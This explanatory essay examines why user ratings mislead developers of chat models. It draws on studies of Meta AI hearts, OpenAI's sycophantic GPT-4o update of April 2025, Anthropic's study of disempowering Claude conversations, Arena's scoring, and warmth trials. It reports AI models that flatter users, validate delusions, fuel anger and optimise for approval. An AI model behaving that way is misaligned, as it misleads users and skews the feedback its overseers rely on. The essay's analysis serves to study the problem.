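Very few people leave ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold a message to add a heart. About one message in a thousand received one. Hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and chats in which users bonded with the AI, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. For example, a parent planning a quiz night might put a heart on "Good luck with the quiz night!" but not on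 the plan.

Some users rate replies mostly when something goes wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a product whose estimated quality was 34% based on user ratings and 83% after correction. A difference in how often users rate good and bad replies can produce a gap that large. Suppose 830 of 1,000 replies are good and 170 are bad. If users rate 1% of the good replies and 9.5% of the bad ones, they leave about 8 positive ratings and 16 negative ones, so 34% of the ratings are positive.

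The design of the feedback tool matters too. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to review 32 AI products that ask for feedback. Common problems included unclear wording and buttons that were hard to find. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the reply was wrong, rude or too long.

An A/B test removes part of the problem by randomly giving users one of two versions. Clicking habits should be about the same in both groups, so a clear difference in ratings must come from the versions. Han and colleagues ran such a test after training a model partly to earn hearts. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary version. If the ordinary version received about one heart per thousand messages, that is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

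Training the model to earn more hearts also made it more "bubbly" and lowered its automatic scores for helpfulness and safety. Too much of this training could also lead it to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The program that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals, even when they are right.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot will probably give more hearts and come back more often. Coming back also doesn't prove that the chatbot is good for them. Roller and colleagues made a similar point about prizes for long chats.

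### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public problem with user ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring replies. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

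Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release process didn't test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

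By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but unproven, because it didn't report a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The case is stronger evidence about the risk of testing a model with the same signal used to train it. OpenAI relied partly on thumbs ratings for both, so if users give flattery a thumbs-up, the tests would have tended to miss the flattery that training had encouraged. User feedback was still of some use after release, as it was among the evidence OpenAI monitored over the two days in which it recognised the problem.

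OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns like those the testers raised, even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Higher ratings for flagged conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower the user, by which they mean leaving someone with false beliefs or value judgements that aren't really their own, or leading them to act in ways that don't fit their values. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, on four levels from none to severe.

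| Category | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

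Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, 0.076% (about one in 1,300) had severe potential for reality distortion. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

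The researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations. The pattern was similar across subjects, so people rating personal chats more generously than coding help doesn't fully explain it.

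The ratings were different when the conversation showed signs of actual disempowerment. If users had apparently acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, ratings were well below average, unsurprisingly, since the signs often included regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted. But ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, because someone who thinks the AI has revealed the truth has no reason to mark it down.

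Part of the pattern could come from which users choose to leave a rating. A user whose chatbot took their side in an argument may be more likely to leave one than a user whose chatbot gently disagreed. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a conversation with more cautious replies.

AI models assigned the flags, which adds more uncertainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that confused mild with moderate would pass, even though the cutoff for flagging a conversation lies between those two levels.

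The definitions may also partly explain the link with high ratings. A user who keeps asking for messages to send and answers "perfect" each time is obviously pleased, and is also more likely to be in a flagged conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and is used to help train chat models. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. Training on preferences therefore doesn't have to reproduce the pattern in the thumbs data, but this preference model didn't correct it either.

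### Signals inferred from behaviour

Companies can also learn from users who never click a rating button, by recording whether they download a file, rephrase a request, complain or come back the next day. But leaving can be hard to interpret, because a parent who leaves after getting a quiz plan may have gone to use it or may have given up.

Follow-up messages are more informative because they can describe what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used an AI model to find corrections, rephrased requests and similar feedback in real conversations. A second model judged that only 47.9% of this feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. A company that counted every such correction as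 an error would penalise the model for missing preferences the user had not yet stated.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had models revise the faulty replies, with and without the user's feedback. In the real conversations, a larger model resolved the complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. Feedback should help any model, and the gap shows how often the model failed to identify the problem without it.

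An AI judge often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because a separate automatic check decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with a person's verdicts (kappa 0.24). On errors the researchers planted, the check agreed much better (kappa 0.81), but the judge still preferred the larger model's corrected reply only 54.6% of the time. User feedback can therefore reveal faults that automatic judges overlook.

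Arena uses behaviour to rank agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). In one week, people gave them 160,480 tasks, about a tenth of which were planning or brainstorming. Arena picks the model for each session at random and records signals such as whether users mark the task as done, whether they praise the result more than they complain, and how well the model responds to corrections. An agent could still raise its praise score by flattering users.

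The steerability score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Arena changed it in September 2026 because models got no credit for avoiding mistakes in the first place. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 100 |
| Replies the user had to correct | 20 | 4 |
| Mistakes fixed after the correction | 16 | 2 |
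| Share of mistakes fixed (old score) | 80% | 50% |
| Replies that needed no correction | 80% | 96% |

Model A wins on the old score even though it made five times as many mistakes and left more of them unfixed. The new score covers every reply Arena can judge, and it weights repeated corrections more heavily than a mistake the model fixes straight away.

Choosing models at random couldn't prevent this error, because it makes the sessions comparable at the start, but the old score used only the moments after a model had made a mistake. A good model's few mistakes probably come on the hardest requests, where they are also harder to fix. In October, Arena corrected a similar flaw in its score for recovering from failed computer commands. The score had left out sessions without failures.

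### Four weeks with a warm or cold model

To find out how opinions change with use, researchers have to follow the same people over time. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants chatted with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

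Everyone talked to a version of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers made it warmer or colder with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. The five settings ranged from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1), with the unaltered model at 0. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own. In tests, asking a steered model to change its manner had little effect, whereas a model that was only instructed to be warm or cold was much easier to sway.

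The researchers randomly assigned the model's warmth, whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. About 400 people used each warmth setting. Because of the random assignment, the groups should have been alike at the start, so a clear difference in their later ratings can be attributed to warmth. Of the 1,996 people who began chatting, 1,820 reached the last session, and dropout was similar across the groups.

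In the first chat, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth chat, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per chat for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings of the cold versions. This change occurred across chats, so it is separate from any recency effect within a single conversation.

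Helpfulness ratings were much steadier. The warm and cold versions differed by only 0.2 points on average, and the gap didn't change significantly over the month. A one-day test would therefore have exaggerated the appeal of warmth but measured helpfulness roughly correctly. The trial is good evidence that first impressions of a model's personality fade, at least with one older model and short, paid chats, but not that first impressions are generally wrong.

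Participants liked a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 more than higher or lower ones. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

Attachment grew while the lead in engagingness shrank. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer models. But most of the rise came in the last week, when the chats really were ending, so attachment may not have grown steadily. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the AI.

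Kirk and colleagues also ran a single-exposure study with 1,506 other people from the same pool. These participants had one session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered a follow-up survey a month later, with no study chats in between. The researchers again randomly assigned warmth, topic and memory, so they could test whether one warm conversation had a lasting effect. They found no significant effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship, whereas in the main trial the warm versions raised that intention by 5.8 points compared with the cold ones.

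However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, so comparing the two groups directly gives weaker evidence. For example, 44% of people in the month-long trial chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of the single-session group. Repeated chats may have caused this, but people who stay in a month-long study may also be more inclined to say goodbye anyway.

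### When use changes the judge

Using a chat model can also change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, participants answered whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

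| Topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Preferences shifted towards AI in the two groups whose conversations could become personal, but hardly changed in the third. Daily use alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause the shift.

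The groups already differed before the first chat, though. At that point, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. With around 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Dropout may be the cause. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and the analysis excluded those who missed too many tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been especially likely to leave the personal group. The researchers adjusted for participants' initial preferences, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also recorded only what participants said they would choose, not whether participants talked less to friends or family.

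Two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Participants chose whether to describe an emotional experience to an AI or to a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

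The ratings of these chats also depended on which partner people had wanted. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the human only if they had originally chosen the AI, although an automatic check found no difference in empathy between its replies to those who had chosen it and those who hadn't. Someone who wanted a different partner can therefore give the same quality of support a different score.

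Several randomised experiments provide fairly good evidence that use changes preferences. In Kirk's trial, for example, warm models affected participants' intentions. Rising standards among Arena voters are consistent with this, but Arena didn't randomly assign voters' earlier experience. There is less evidence that use changes how people score a particular reply.

### Liking a model and benefiting from it

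Because ratings alone can't show whether a popular model is good for its users, Kirk and colleagues measured participants' depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. They found no significant difference between the warm and cold versions. For emotional health, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05. Warm chats left people in a slightly better mood immediately afterwards, but this effect shrank over the month.

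The warm versions were more likeable, but they didn't improve wellbeing or measurably damage it. Topic had a small effect. People who discussed emotional issues ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group did better and the emotional group did about the same. This suggests that the gap arose more because the policy chats helped than because the emotional chats did harm, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

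Averages could hide harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at the end of each week's chats grew while their liking for the AI fell. Kirk and colleagues also estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. The classification isn't a medical diagnosis, though, and sadness rose generally in the last week.

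The evidence that people like things that don't benefit them is weaker than the evidence that warmth loses its appeal and that use changes preferences. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured risk, not what happened to people afterwards. OpenAI withdrew its update because it judged the behaviour harmful, but didn't publish a measurement of harm to users. The month-long trial shows that people can prefer a model that does them no measurable good, but not that the preferred model is worse for them.

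Users may also have good reasons to value a conversation that an outsider would flag. Someone who finds it painful to write to an estranged brother may know exactly what they want to say and be glad to have a chatbot word it, but a stranger reading the transcript would see only a person handing over an intimate message. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They note that patients often defer to doctors, and that deferring is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. They also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. People can also enjoy a friendly chatbot for its own sake, even if it doesn't reduce their anxiety.

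This defence works better for delegated decisions than for false beliefs. A user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees their colleagues are spying on them, but only because they think the claim is true. If they later learned it was false, they would probably want to take the rating back.

Asking people again after they have seen the results would help separate these cases. The parent planning the fundraiser might give a cheerful quiz plan a thumbs-up when it arrives, then a thumbs-down on the night of the quiz after finding that the hall is too small.
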